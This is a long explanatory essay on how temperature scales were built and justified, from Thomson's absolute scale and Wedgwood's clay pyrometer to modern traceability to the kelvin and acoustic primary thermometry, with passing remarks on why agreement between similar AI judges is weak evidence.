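William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but saw that it left the theory unfinished. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he granted that air was the most dependable choice for practical work. But he argued that a rigorous standard would have to specify a particular gas at a particular pressure, and that the scale would then be only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He also rejected the idea behind De Luc's mixtures, that equal additions of heat should count as equal steps of temperature, because experiments had by then shown that specific heats vary.

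Thomson found what he wanted in the theory of heat engines. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the most work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives it. It doesn't matter whether the engine runs on steam or air. So Thomson proposed to define a degree by work. On his scale, a unit of heat passing from one body to another a degree cooler would yield the same amount of work at any temperature.

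Thomson could use Regnault's measurements of steam to estimate how this scale compared with the air thermometer. According to NYU's notes on Chang's fourth chapter, the two scales agree at 0 and 100 by construction, but 200 on the air thermometer is about 180 on Thomson's scale.

This first version did not last. Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a waterwheel, and in 1848 Thomson still thought the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible". James Joule persuaded him otherwise. In 1854 Thomson published a second definition, based on a reversible engine that takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out heat Q₂ at another. The ratio of the two *absolute temperatures* is the ratio of the two quantities of heat:

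T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

For example, an ideal engine working between boiling and freezing water takes in about 373 units of heat for every 273 it gives out, and turns the other 100 into work. If we also set 100 degrees between freezing and boiling, then freezing is at about 273 and boiling at about 373. An ideal engine running on any other fluid would have to give the same ratio.

Thomson had some freedom in choosing this definition and used it to keep the new scale close to the air thermometer. Joule had conjectured that a quantity in Carnot's theory was inversely proportional to the air thermometer's temperature, measured from the point where the pressure of the air would fall to zero. Thomson and Joule called this "a more convenient assumption" and based the new scale on it. Staying close to the existing thermometer is another case of the principle of respect. The first scale differed from the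 air thermometer by 20 degrees at 200, while the second turned out to differ by about a fifth of a degree.

### How to correct a thermometer with its own readings

Nobody can build Carnot's engine, because it would need frictionless pistons, perfect insulation, and heat that flowed between bodies at the same temperature. Thomson needed a real instrument that came close to his definition, and he used an imaginary instrument to find one.

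An *ideal gas* obeys the simple gas law exactly, and when it expands at constant temperature, all the heat it absorbs becomes work. That work is W = c·t·log(v₁/v₀), where t is the temperature on the gas's own scale, v₀ and v₁ are the volumes before and after, and c is a constant. In a reversible engine running on this gas, v₁/v₀ is the same for the hot expansion and the cold compression, so the heat taken in and the heat given out have the same ratio as the two gas temperatures. Thomson defined the ratio of absolute temperatures as this ratio of heats, so an ideal-gas thermometer would read absolute temperature directly.

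Joule and Thomson found a way to measure how far real gases depart from ideal behavior. They forced gas through a narrow opening and checked whether its temperature changed. A real gas typically cools slightly, whereas an ideal gas would stay at the same temperature. They used the size of the change to calculate how far an air thermometer differs from the absolute scale. With the two scales matched at 0 and 100, the air thermometer read 0.04 of a degree high at 40, 0.18 low at 200 and 0.41 low at 300.

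These corrections are small, but the reasoning behind them is circular, because Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which had not been corrected to the absolute scale.

NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later dealt with this, in work dated 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where R is a constant and φ is the gas's small departure from the ideal. Joule and Thomson's data gave them a formula for φ:

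φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The T in this formula should be an absolute temperature, but the data came from ordinary thermometers. Callendar and Le Chatelier used the ordinary readings, reasoning that φ is tiny and the two scales nearly agree. They used the result to correct the air thermometer. One can then recalculate φ with the corrected thermometer, correct the thermometer again, and repeat.

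An invented example with much larger corrections shows how this works. Suppose a gas thermometer reads 200, and experiments show that above 100 degrees it reads low by a tenth of the difference between the true temperature and 100. The correction depends on the true temperature, which we don't know, so we start by using the reading in its place. At 200 the correction is 10, which gives 210. At 210 the correction is 11, which we add to the original reading to get 211. The next rounds give 211.1 and 211.11. Each change is a tenth of the one before, so the results converge on 211.11…, the only temperature whose correction, added to the reading, gives that same temperature.

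Each round computes Tₙ₊₁ = t + c(Tₙ), where t is the reading and c(T) is the correction at temperature T. The procedure converges if a one-degree change in T always changes c(T) by less than some fixed fraction of a degree (a tenth in the example), because each round then multiplies the remaining error by that fraction or less.

Now suppose the thermometer reads high, by one and a half times the amount by which the true temperature exceeds 100. A reading of 200 has a consistent answer, 140, because 140 plus 1.5 × 40 is 200. But if we take 200 as the first guess, the correction is −150, which gives 50. The correction at 50 is +75, and adding it to the original reading of 200 gives 275. The next round gives −62.5. Each guess is further from 140 than the last. NYU's notes on Chang's later chapters make a similar point about Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction and can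 fail if the first guess is too far from the solution.

Callendar and Le Chatelier were far from this danger. By their formula, at normal pressure and above freezing, an error of one degree in the T used to calculate φ changes the corrected temperature by less than a two-hundredth of a degree, so Joule and Thomson could stop after one correction with little harm. In principle, though, a small first correction doesn't guarantee that the later ones will shrink. Chang would want people to check that they do for each gas, and then to show that thermometers filled with different gases, each corrected with its own data, all give the same scale.

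That second check matters because convergence alone does not make the answer right. In the first example, suppose the experiments were bad and the thermometer really reads low by a fifth of the excess over 100, not a tenth. The true temperature is then 225. The iteration would still settle on 211.11, just as smoothly, with nothing in the shrinking corrections to hint at the mistake. A thermometer filled with a different gas, with different errors in its data, would probably settle somewhere else. (Modern laboratories have several *primary* thermometers, which measure absolute temperature through quite different physical effects.)

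### What does agreement show?

By the late nineteenth century, physicists had a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and they could correct their thermometers to match it more closely. Philosophers still disagree about whether this brought physicists closer to the truth about temperature.

Chang thinks that is the wrong way to describe progress. People can judge whether a new standard is more precise, more consistent or wider in scope than the old one, but they cannot compare a measurement directly with the truth, even if truth is the ultimate aim of science. He goes further about absolute temperature, saying that its "real" values came into being when physicists succeeded in connecting the abstract definition to actual instruments, so there were no existing values for Thomson to approach. The comparison with Newton's method fails here, because an equation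 has its solution whether or not anyone finds it.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also denies that anyone can look at nature, theory and measurement separately and check one against another.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, accepts nearly all of this history and still defends a limited realism. The argument rests on cases where methods with different assumptions arrive at the same number. The main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin got it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan got it from the electric charge on oil drops, which Brownian motion disturbed. Other physicists got similar values from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. If the number were a product of one method's assumptions, we would not expect the other methods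 to reproduce it.

Isaac adds an argument from precision. When a classification runs into problems, people can redraw its boundaries, as astronomers did when they decided Pluto was not a planet, but they can't change the distance between 6.0 and 6.4, which was settled before anyone measured anything. Early values of Avogadro's number had two or three significant figures. Millikan had four by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had more than nine. No agreement among scientists can produce such precision if the thing they are measuring isn't stable. So Isaac concludes that successful measurement finds "fixed points", stable features of the world that will survive even if our theories about them change.

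Van Fraassen (2008) interprets the same episode differently in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. Perrin took molecules for granted from the start rather than discovering them, and he modelled them as hard elastic spheres even though other physicists' work already showed that this could not be right. His measurements count as measurements of molecules only if one accepts the theory. Van Fraassen thinks Perrin's achievement was to complete the theory's *empirical grounding*, so that every quantity in it could be calculated from measurements and different methods gave the same result.

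Van Fraassen guards against circularity by adopting a requirement from the philosopher Clark Glymour that the same measurements could have had another outcome that would have refuted the hypothesis. For example, the gas law is pressure × volume = R × temperature, where R is an unknown constant. If a gas has temperature 30 at pressure 2 and volume 3, then R is 0.2. If it has temperature 15 at pressure 3 and volume 1, R is again 0.2. Had the second temperature been 11, no single value of R would have fitted both measurements.

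One such failure began in the 1820s, when the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, hoping to improve the atomic theory, and got results that seemed irreconcilable with it. By 1836 he wanted to remove the word "atom" from chemistry.

So Isaac and van Fraassen disagree less than their labels suggest. Both think that the agreement depended on nature and could have failed. Isaac even concedes that the agreement doesn't establish that matter is made of particles, because every method assumed it. They still disagree about the number itself. Isaac thinks it reflects something about the world that would be there without the theory, while van Fraassen thinks the evidence is always relative to a theory.

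Isaac seems to be right about Avogadro's number, since it is hard to see why oil drops and the blue sky should give the same value unless there is something to count. Temperature is a harder case for his view, because he says that the distances between the fixed points fully describe them. Thomson gave two definitions of temperature, neither dependent on any substance. The step from 100 to 200 on the air thermometer is only about four-fifths as large as the step from 0 to 100 under the first definition, but about equal to it under the second. Water boils and tin melts at stable points, and the order of those points is a fact of nature, but the distances between them depend partly on which definition Thomson preferred.

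The METR researcher who ran the book club, and who values agreement between measures only as a sign of a single cause behind them, has a reply to this. "Temperature" should be the name of whatever cause has the simplest and most reliable relationships with everything else that seems to involve heat. Absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7 would be connected to all the same phenomena, but in a more complicated way, so it has a weaker claim to the name. The repainted thermometers lose for the same reason. (The researcher doesn't say whether this contradicts Chang, since some people at the book club thought it didn't.)

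This also gives a way to weigh particular agreements. Two air thermometers at different densities are nearly the same instrument, so their agreement is some evidence, but not much. Agreement between air and hydrogen thermometers, each corrected with its own data, would be better evidence, and agreement with a method that used no gas would be better still. Two AI judges trained on much the same text are closer to Regnault's pair of air thermometers than to Perrin's and Millikan's measurements, so their agreement may come from a shared error.

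The researcher adds a caveat that Claude Opus 4.5 raised when reviewing the argument. Two instruments can agree because they track different properties that happen to rise and fall together over the tested range. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the instruments differ more in design and agree over a wider range of conditions. For example, mercury thermometers made of crystal and of ordinary glass agree well enough at 150 degrees that someone who tested no higher would have had little reason to doubt either.

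## How Wedgwood and his successors measured heat beyond the thermometer's range

Between 1733 and 1743 Johann Gmelin explored Siberia with a mercury thermometer that once read −120°F. He trusted it because he thought an instrument was safe from the deceptions of the senses. But according to NYU's notes on the third chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, the mercury had frozen. Mercury shrinks as it solidifies, so the column drops much further than it would from cold alone.

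In St Petersburg in 1759–60, Joseph Adam Braun cooled a thermometer in nitric acid and snow and discovered that mercury can freeze. Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* describes how Braun took the thermometer out to check for damage and found the bulb intact and the mercury solid. The mercury didn't move for more than twelve minutes.

Mercury thermometers also can't measure the heat of a pottery kiln, because mercury boils at 356°C (about 675°F) and kilns reach around 1,000°C. V&A's *Pyrometer* explains that potteries relied on skilled workers to estimate the heat, with inconsistent results. If two people disagreed about a kiln's temperature, they had no accepted thermometer to settle it.

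### Degrees Wedgwood

The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted a thermometer for kilns, and thought chemists needed one too. He wrote in *An Attempt to make a Thermometer* (1782) that a craftsman felt the lack of one when trying to follow published experiments on how fire affects minerals. Embleton (2023) recounts in *Degrees Wedgwood* that Wedgwood first tried to judge heat by the colours that test pieces took on in the kiln. He gave that up and instead used the fact that clay shrinks when fired and stays shrunk after it cools.

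Chaldecott, in *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)*, describes the instrument from Wedgwood's notebooks. The gauge was a channel that narrowed evenly from 0.5 inch to 0.3 inch and was marked with 240 divisions. An unfired clay cylinder just fitted the wide end, at zero. After firing, the user let the cylinder cool and slid it along the channel until it stuck. The mark there gave the heat in degrees Wedgwood (°W), so one degree was a shrinkage of 1/600 of the cylinder's original width.

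Wedgwood tested the clay carefully by dropping pieces into a red-hot crucible one at a time, a minute apart, for forty minutes, and taking them all out three minutes after the last. He measured them and concluded that three minutes was long enough for a piece to shrink fully. But clay goes on shrinking if the heat continues, and a long firing can shrink it as much as a shorter firing at a much higher temperature. Chaldecott points out that nobody could have shown this at the time, because nobody could hold a furnace at one temperature for long enough.

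With help from the London Mint, Wedgwood published melting points for copper (27°W), silver (28°W), gold (32°W) and cast iron (130°W). The copper figure was wrong, since copper melts at a higher temperature than silver. Wedgwood's own best trial had put copper at 32 or 33°W, but he used the Mint's figure.

### A silver bridge to Fahrenheit

Clay begins to shrink only at red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so Wedgwood couldn't compare his clay directly with a mercury thermometer. In *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), he used the expansion of a silver block to connect the two. Silver stays solid both in boiling water and at red heat, so he could compare it with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones.

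Wedgwood measured the block in a second tapering gauge. Between spring water at 50°F and boiling water at 212°F, the reading rose by 8 divisions, or 20.25°F per division. At the boiling point of mercury, which people then put at 600°F, the reading was 27.5, an average of 20°F per division from 50°F. The two rates nearly agreed, and he adopted 20°F.

Next he heated the silver and some clay pieces together in an oven. At a low red heat, the silver gauge read 66 and the clay 2.25°W. At a stronger heat, they read 92 and 6.25°W. At 20°F per division, the silver readings correspond to 1,370°F and 1,890°F. A difference of 4°W therefore equaled 520°F, or 130°F per degree Wedgwood, which put 0°W at 1,077.5°F. Several trials gave almost identical results.

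This conversion gives silver a melting point of 28 × 130 + 1,077.5, or about 4,717°F, compared with the modern value of 1,763°F. It gives cast iron a melting point of nearly 18,000°F, compared with a true value of a little over 2,100°F.

Wedgwood calculated that the silver block reached 1,890°F in the second trial, yet it was still solid enough to push along the gauge. Silver melts below that temperature, so his figure must have been too high. He had no reason to notice the error, because his scale put silver's melting point almost 3,000 degrees above 1,890°F.

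So the upper temperature in the link was at least 127 degrees too high. The error would be modest near 6°W, but Wedgwood used a span of only 4°W to set the rate for a scale of 240°W. If the lower temperature was right, each degree of error in the upper one grows to 6.4 degrees at 28°W and 32 degrees at 130°W. An error of 127 degrees would add about 800 degrees to the melting point of silver and 4,000 to that of cast iron.

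Correcting a single mistake could also make the answer worse. Wedgwood took mercury's boiling point to be 600°F, but it is 675°F. With the right figure, he would have got nearly 23°F per division instead of 20, and would have put silver's melting point at about 5,350°F. His two rates for silver would also no longer have matched closely, because their agreement was partly an accident of the wrong boiling point.

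The conversion would have been wrong even with a perfect link, because the clay did not shrink evenly as the temperature rose. By modern melting points, the 102 Wedgwood degrees between silver and cast iron cover only about 400°F, so each is roughly 4°F instead of 130°F. Wedgwood had assumed that shrinkage was proportional to temperature above red heat, and he had no independent thermometer to test this.

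Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* (2021) notes that the pyrometer was still useful in a pottery, whatever the true temperature was. To repeat last month's firing, a potter needs the clay to shrink by the same amount, but doesn't need to know the temperature in Fahrenheit.

But other people had trouble getting the same results. Wedgwood's first supply of clay ran out, and the next batch, from the same place, shrank differently. Users of the later pieces found that silver melted at 22°W, not 28. French chemists tried to make their own pieces from a published analysis that put the clay's alumina content at 25%, when the analyst's true figure was about 44%. Their pieces worked badly, and they lost confidence in Wedgwood's instrument. It failed what Regnault would later call the test of comparability.

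### The rivals

The critics needed another way to measure furnace heat, but each alternative relied on an assumption that nobody had tested at those temperatures.

An *ice calorimeter* measures how much ice a hot object melts as it cools to the freezing point. The result gives the object's starting temperature only if its specific heat is the same at all temperatures. Wedgwood tried this method after reading a summary of Lavoisier and Laplace's work, but his ice was below the freezing point, so some of the meltwater froze again. The summary had omitted the original paper's warning against using ice that cold. He got inconsistent results and abandoned the method, which might have given him a second check on his clay.

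Others timed how long a hot object took to cool to a temperature they could measure, then calculated its original temperature. This requires a law of cooling that still holds at furnace heat. A metal pyrometer measures temperature by the expansion of a bar, usually platinum, and is accurate only if the metal expands as evenly in a furnace as it does in boiling water. An air thermometer needs a container that survives the furnace, and James Prinsep made one of gold. There was no special reason to trust the accuracy of air thermometers until Regnault's work in the 1840s, and even he tested them only to about 340°C.

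Chaldecott's figures for the melting point of silver show how the results compared:

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Silver melts at (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1782 | Wedgwood and the Mint | Shrinking clay (converted to Fahrenheit in 1784) | 4,717 |
| 1821 | Daniell | Expansion of platinum | 2,233 |
| 1827 | Prinsep | Metal alloys checked against an air thermometer | 1,830 |
| 1830 | Daniell | Expansion of platinum, improved design | 1,873 |
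| 1836 | Pouillet | Thermocouple checked against an air thermometer | 1,832 |
| 1879 | Violle | Calorimetry | 1,749 |

(A *thermocouple* is a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated.)

By 1836 three results were within 43 degrees of one another, and Wedgwood's Fahrenheit figure was more than 2,800 degrees higher than any of them. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

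Some people tried to keep the clay and change the conversion to Fahrenheit. In 1810 the French chemist Guyton de Morveau compared the clay with a platinum pyrometer and proposed 62.5°F per Wedgwood degree, with zero at 517°F. This conversion put the melting point of silver, 22°W, at 1,893°F, which is fairly accurate. But it put cast iron at about 8,700°F, and its zero was well below the red heat at which the clay starts to shrink. No straight-line conversion could fit silver, cast iron and the start of shrinkage together.

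### What it takes to extend a scale

Chang argues that people already had beliefs about the heat in a kiln before they could measure it. They took it to be more of the same thing that makes water boil, which is why Wedgwood and his readers wanted a conversion to Fahrenheit. On this account, Wedgwood could get the temperature wrong even though no accepted method of measuring it existed. Chang is replying to the view of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. On Bridgman's view, clay-heat and mercury-heat are two concepts, and strictly they should have different names.

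Chang therefore requires a new standard to fit whatever the concept already means in the new range, which he calls *conformity*. People could tell which of two metals melts first by heating them together, for example, so a scale that puts copper below silver has a problem even if nobody knows either temperature. There are then two conditions on the numbers:

- Where the old and new instruments both work, their results must be consistent. Chang calls this *overlap*.
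- Where the old instrument doesn't work, several new methods must agree with one another. Chang calls this *mutual grounding*, and it amounts to a requirement of convergence.

A furnace thermometer must agree with an ordinary one where their ranges overlap, such as at the boiling point of water, but that agreement gives little evidence about temperatures far above the overlap. Wedgwood's silver agreed with mercury up to what he thought was 600°F, and he then relied on it at temperatures two or three times as high. The clay overlapped with the silver for only four degrees.

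Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, points out that extending a scale beyond the range two instruments share requires an extra assumption, that an error too small to notice within that range will stay small outside it. People normally discover an instrument's errors by comparing it with another, but the old instrument can't provide that comparison beyond the shared range.

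Some errors begin only in the new range. A mercury thermometer that works in a mild winter becomes unreliable when the mercury freezes. A platinum bar softens at red heat, and gas can leak through the walls of a hot platinum bulb that was airtight when cold. More careful comparisons at ordinary temperatures would not have revealed any of these faults.

Jalloh raises a deeper worry, that the two instruments may not measure the same quantity. Clay's shrinkage, for example, depends on time as well as temperature. Jalloh's remedy is dimensional analysis, which checks that an equation doesn't equate different kinds of quantity, such as a mass and a length. If the equations for two instruments involve different kinds of quantity, the instruments can't be measuring the same thing, however well their readings agree. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the readings, but it needs an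 equation for each instrument, and nobody in the 1780s had one for clay.

### When agreement in the new range counts

Chang admits that convergence can look circular. If the platinum scale is good because it agrees with the ice calorimeter, and vice versa, neither has an independent foundation. He offers coherence as a guide to building up a concept, not as a strict justification. By that guide, Wedgwood's rivals had the stronger case because they had several methods that agreed with one another, while he had only one. Chang borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people improving their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it into dry dock.

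Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence if they would not go wrong in the same way. Prinsep's and Pouillet's figures for silver differ by only two degrees, but both men used air thermometers. If air expands unevenly at 1,800°F, both results are wrong, and their agreement would not reveal it. Daniell's platinum bar is a better check on them because it has different weaknesses. For example, a slow leak in an air thermometer would not affect the length of the bar.

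Two methods that use different apparatus and calculations can still share an error. Metals generally expand more per degree as they get hotter, and they also take in more heat per degree. Suppose that over the range up to 2,000°F both effects average ten percent more than in boiling water. An experimenter who ignores these increases will read the temperature of a metal bar at 2,000°F as about 2,200°F from its length, and as about 2,200°F again from the amount of ice it melts.

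Daniell's first figure for silver was 2,233°F. Prinsep then got 1,830°F with air, and Daniell's improved instrument gave 1,873°F. The improvements may have been sound, but people tend to look harder for faults when they know their result disagrees with someone else's. Daniell's second figure is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if he had published it before Prinsep's.

The cold end of the scale gives a cleaner case. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in Canada, stood a mercury thermometer in a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, so he could read its freezing point while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. The reading was −40°F (−40°C). Granados Mateo explains that Henry Cavendish, who designed the experiment, had to assume that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes.

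In 1837 Claude Pouillet tested Hutchins's freezing point for mercury without relying on the metal's contraction. He compared a thermocouple with an air thermometer in a paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, which is much colder than freezing mercury. He then used the thermocouple to measure mercury's freezing point as −40.5°C, and the readings from six alcohol thermometers were all within half a degree of that. This agreement strongly supported Hutchins's result, because instruments based on an electric current, a gas and a liquid were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

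But the modern value is −38.8°C, so Pouillet's instruments agreed more closely with one another than any of them did with it. Similarly, the three results for silver from 1827 to 1836 lie within 43 degrees of one another but are all 67 to 110 degrees too high. They were easily accurate enough to rule out 4,717°F, but anyone who took their spread as their likely error would have been too confident.

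## How a factory thermometer is traced to the definition of the kelvin

Pouillet could only compare his instruments with one another. A dairy that heats milk to 72 °C today has a better option. It can send its thermometer to a calibration laboratory, which has a more accurate thermometer that a national institute has calibrated. The institute's own standards lead back to the definition of the *kelvin*, the international unit of temperature. (One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, but the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273.15 K.)

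### Only results are traceable

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the field's standard dictionary, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, defines metrological traceability as a "property of a measurement result". A result is traceable if it is related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the result's uncertainty.

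By this definition only a measurement result can be traceable, not a thermometer or a laboratory. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, sets out the policy of NIST, the national measurement institute of the United States. It allows the phrase "traceable to NIST" only as shorthand for a result that is traceable to a standard NIST maintains, or through NIST to the international units.

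Suppose the dairy has its thermometer calibrated in January, someone drops it in March, and it reads 72.0 °C in April. The certificate describes the thermometer as it was in January, so the April reading is traceable only if the dairy can show that the thermometer still behaves the same way, for example by checking it in melting ice every week. Possolo and colleagues require such a programme of checks at every link, for both the instrument and the reference that calibrated it. Each link also needs a clearly defined property, a description of the measuring system and a result with a stated uncertainty.

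The dairy has to support its own claim of traceability, and whoever relies on the reading has to judge whether the support is good enough. The laboratory's accreditation is a finding that it is competent to do such work, which isn't enough to show that a particular result is traceable.

A measurement can be traced to a reference other than an international unit. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who finds that 63 of 100 white blood cells are neutrophils. The count needs a standard for what a neutrophil is, such as a varied set of reference images, because tracing it only to the number one would be trivial. Likewise, an AI judge's count of the false statements in 100 answers means little without a reference for what makes a statement false.

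JCGM's definition of traceability comes with a warning that a traceable measurement can still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

### From a constant of nature to a dairy

Since 2019 the definition of the kelvin has fixed the *Boltzmann constant*, k, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant converts temperature into energy, so when something warms by one kelvin, the typical energy of its atoms' random motion, kT, rises by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. The old definition relied on a particular substance, water, and made the kelvin 1/273.16 of the temperature of its triple point.

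A few national institutes apply the definition using *primary thermometers*, which can measure temperature from the Boltzmann constant and the laws of physics, without being calibrated against another thermometer. These instruments are slow and complicated, so metrologists have mostly used them to find the temperatures of fixed points, such as the freezing points of pure metals.

The International Temperature Scale of 1990 assigns a temperature to each of these fixed points. It also specifies which instrument to use between them and which equations convert the instrument's readings into temperatures. From about −259 °C to 962 °C, the instrument is a *platinum resistance thermometer*, a coil of very pure platinum whose electrical resistance rises as it warms.

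A national institute calibrates a platinum thermometer by measuring its resistance at several fixed points. The equations that convert resistance to temperature use the ratio of the thermometer's resistance at the unknown temperature to its resistance at the triple point of water. An error in the triple-point measurement therefore affects every other temperature the thermometer measures.

The accredited laboratory owns a platinum thermometer that the institute has calibrated. It puts this thermometer and the dairy's cheaper one in the same stirred bath, compares their readings at several temperatures and sends the dairy a list of corrections. The dairy applies the correction for 72 °C to its reading of the milk.

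Even good platinum thermometers have a slight version of the fault Regnault found in mercury ones. Two of them can agree at every fixed point and differ a little in between, because no two coils behave exactly alike. Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, count this among the scale's unavoidable uncertainties.

### Adding up the uncertainty

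An *uncertainty budget* lists the sources of error in a measurement and gives a size for each. The usual measure is the *standard uncertainty*, which is the standard deviation of the values the error might plausibly take. Here is an invented budget for the dairy, in millikelvin (mK, thousandths of a kelvin):

| Link | Standard uncertainty (mK) |
|---|---|
| Primary thermometer finds the temperature of a fixed point | 0.1 |
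| National institute calibrates a platinum thermometer | 1 |
| Accredited laboratory calibrates the dairy's thermometer | 5 |
| Dairy measures the milk | 20 |

To combine them, we square each figure, add the squares and take the square root:

u = √(0.1² + 1² + 5² + 20²) = √426.01 ≈ 20.6 mK

The total is barely more than the dairy's own uncertainty of 20 mK. A perfect primary thermometer at the top of the chain would not visibly reduce it. If the dairy halved its uncertainty to 10 mK, the total would fall to 11.2 mK.

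This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so that a high reading at one link makes a high reading at another neither more nor less likely. Independent errors often partly cancel, which is why the total is less than the plain sum of 26.1 mK. For two errors u₁ and u₂ that may be related, the rule is

u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r·u₁·u₂

where r is the correlation between them. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

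Correlated errors could not add much to the dairy's total uncertainty, since adding the individual uncertainties directly gives a figure only about a quarter larger than 20.6. Correlation matters much more in a chain whose links have similar uncertainties. Ten links with an uncertainty of 5 mK each give a total of 15.8 mK if their errors are independent, but 50 mK if the errors all share one cause. A chain of AI models that are trained on similar data and check one another would probably be closer to the second case.

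Real budgets are longer, and *CCT-K7.2021* (Peruzzi, Dedyulin and colleagues, 2023) gives one for comparing two vessels of water at the triple point, in microkelvin (µK, millionths of a kelvin). The largest item, at 7.8 µK, is stray heat from the room and the bath. The second largest, at 6.8 µK, is the heat that the measuring current produces in the thermometer. The researchers correct for this by measuring at two currents and calculating what the thermometer would show at zero current. Smaller items for water depth, electronics and differences between batches of ice bring the total to 13.1 µK.

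This budget leaves out some errors because they affect both measurements equally. The researchers measured both vessels with the same thermometer and reference resistor, so an error in the resistor's value cancels when they subtract one result from the other. The thermometer's resistance shifted noticeably partway through the work, but this didn't affect the comparison because they compared the vessels day by day. Shared errors like these would still matter if the aim were to measure the value of either vessel on its own.

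### A thermometer that needs no other thermometer

The calibration chain for temperature ends at a *primary method*. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) is the official guide to putting the definition into practice. It requires that people can completely describe and understand a primary method, with a full statement of its uncertainty. Most importantly, the method must not need a reference standard of the same quantity, so a primary thermometer cannot rely on calibration by another thermometer.

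The most accurate primary thermometers measure the speed of sound in a gas. Sound travels faster in a hot gas because the atoms move faster. In an ideal gas the relation is

u² = γkT/m

where u is now the speed of sound, T the temperature, k the Boltzmann constant and m the average mass of a gas particle. The ratio γ compares the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure with the heat needed at constant volume. For gases made of single atoms, such as helium and argon, theory gives 5/3.

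Suppose sound travels through argon at 320 metres per second. An argon atom has a mass of about 6.634 × 10⁻²⁶ kg. Rearranging the formula gives T = mu²/(γk), which comes to about 295.2 K, or 22 °C, without a thermometer reading.

Doing this to a few parts in a million is much harder. The experimenters fill a nearly spherical metal shell with gas and find the frequencies at which the gas resonates, as the air in a bottle does when someone blows across the top. They need the shell's size to convert a frequency into a speed, and they get it from the shell's microwave resonances. The gas must be very pure, because a contaminant would change m.

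Real gases also depart slightly from the formula. Physicists traditionally correct for this by repeating the measurement at several pressures and extrapolating to zero pressure, where the formula is exact. They can now calculate the correction for helium from quantum theory, so Gavioso and colleagues say that measuring at a single pressure can be enough, which makes the work about ten times faster.

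The regress ends only for temperature. The experiment still requires measurements of length, time and mass, which have their own calibration chains. It also requires the theory that connects sound to temperature, which physicists developed and tested with the help of ordinary thermometers. This is Chang's second circular problem again. Metrologists repeated this circular process enough times, with enough ways for the results to disagree, that the formula now deserves more trust than any of the thermometers that helped to establish it.

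Gavioso and colleagues report that a 1979 acoustic experiment measured the gas constant (which is proportional to k) with an uncertainty of 8.4 parts per million. In 1988 Michael Moldover and colleagues at NIST used a spherical shell to reduce the uncertainty to 1.8 parts per million, and by 2017 the best acoustic value of k had an uncertainty of 0.6 parts per million. These experiments used a known temperature, usually the triple point of water, to measure k. Now that k has a fixed value, the same experiment can be used to measure temperature.

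When the definition changed, the remaining uncertainty in k moved to the temperature of the triple point of water. That temperature had been exactly 273.16 K by definition, and is now 273.16 K with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mK.

Most laboratories avoid the absolute measurement and use a ratio. They measure the speed of sound at the unknown temperature and again at the triple point of water:

T = 273.16 × u²(T) / u²(triple point)

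The mass of the atoms and many of the apparatus's faults cancel, as the resistor's error did in the comparison of two vessels. The faults cancel only if they are the same at both temperatures, which is harder to ensure when the temperatures are further apart.

### Who decides that a method is primary?

The Consultative Committee for Thermometry accepts a method only if it meets six conditions:

- The committee has examined and approved at least one complete uncertainty budget.
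- The uncertainty is no more than about ten times the best that anyone has achieved, or than users need.
- At least two independent realisations of the method have reached the necessary uncertainty.
- Someone has compared the results with those of methods already accepted.
- The method works over a temperature range that is useful to science or industry.
- Published descriptions are detailed enough for other experts to carry it out independently.

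An uncertainty budget includes only the errors its writers thought of. Building the apparatus twice may expose a fault in one copy, and comparing it with another method may expose a mistake in the theory behind both copies. The comparison requirement also formalizes Chang's principle of respect, since a new method must be checked against established ones. The earliest primary thermometers could not be checked against accepted methods, so trust in them came from the longer history of gas thermometers that Regnault and Thomson had improved.

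One accepted alternative, *Johnson noise thermometry*, measures the tiny random voltage that moving charges produce in a resistor, which has almost nothing in common with sound in a gas. The committee reports that acoustic measurements have confirmed the noise thermometry results, which have an uncertainty of about four parts per million. But in the same guide it cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the lowest uncertainties claimed for acoustic thermometers, about one part per million. Noise thermometry alone cannot confirm them, because an acoustic thermometer could be wrong by two parts per million and still agree with it.

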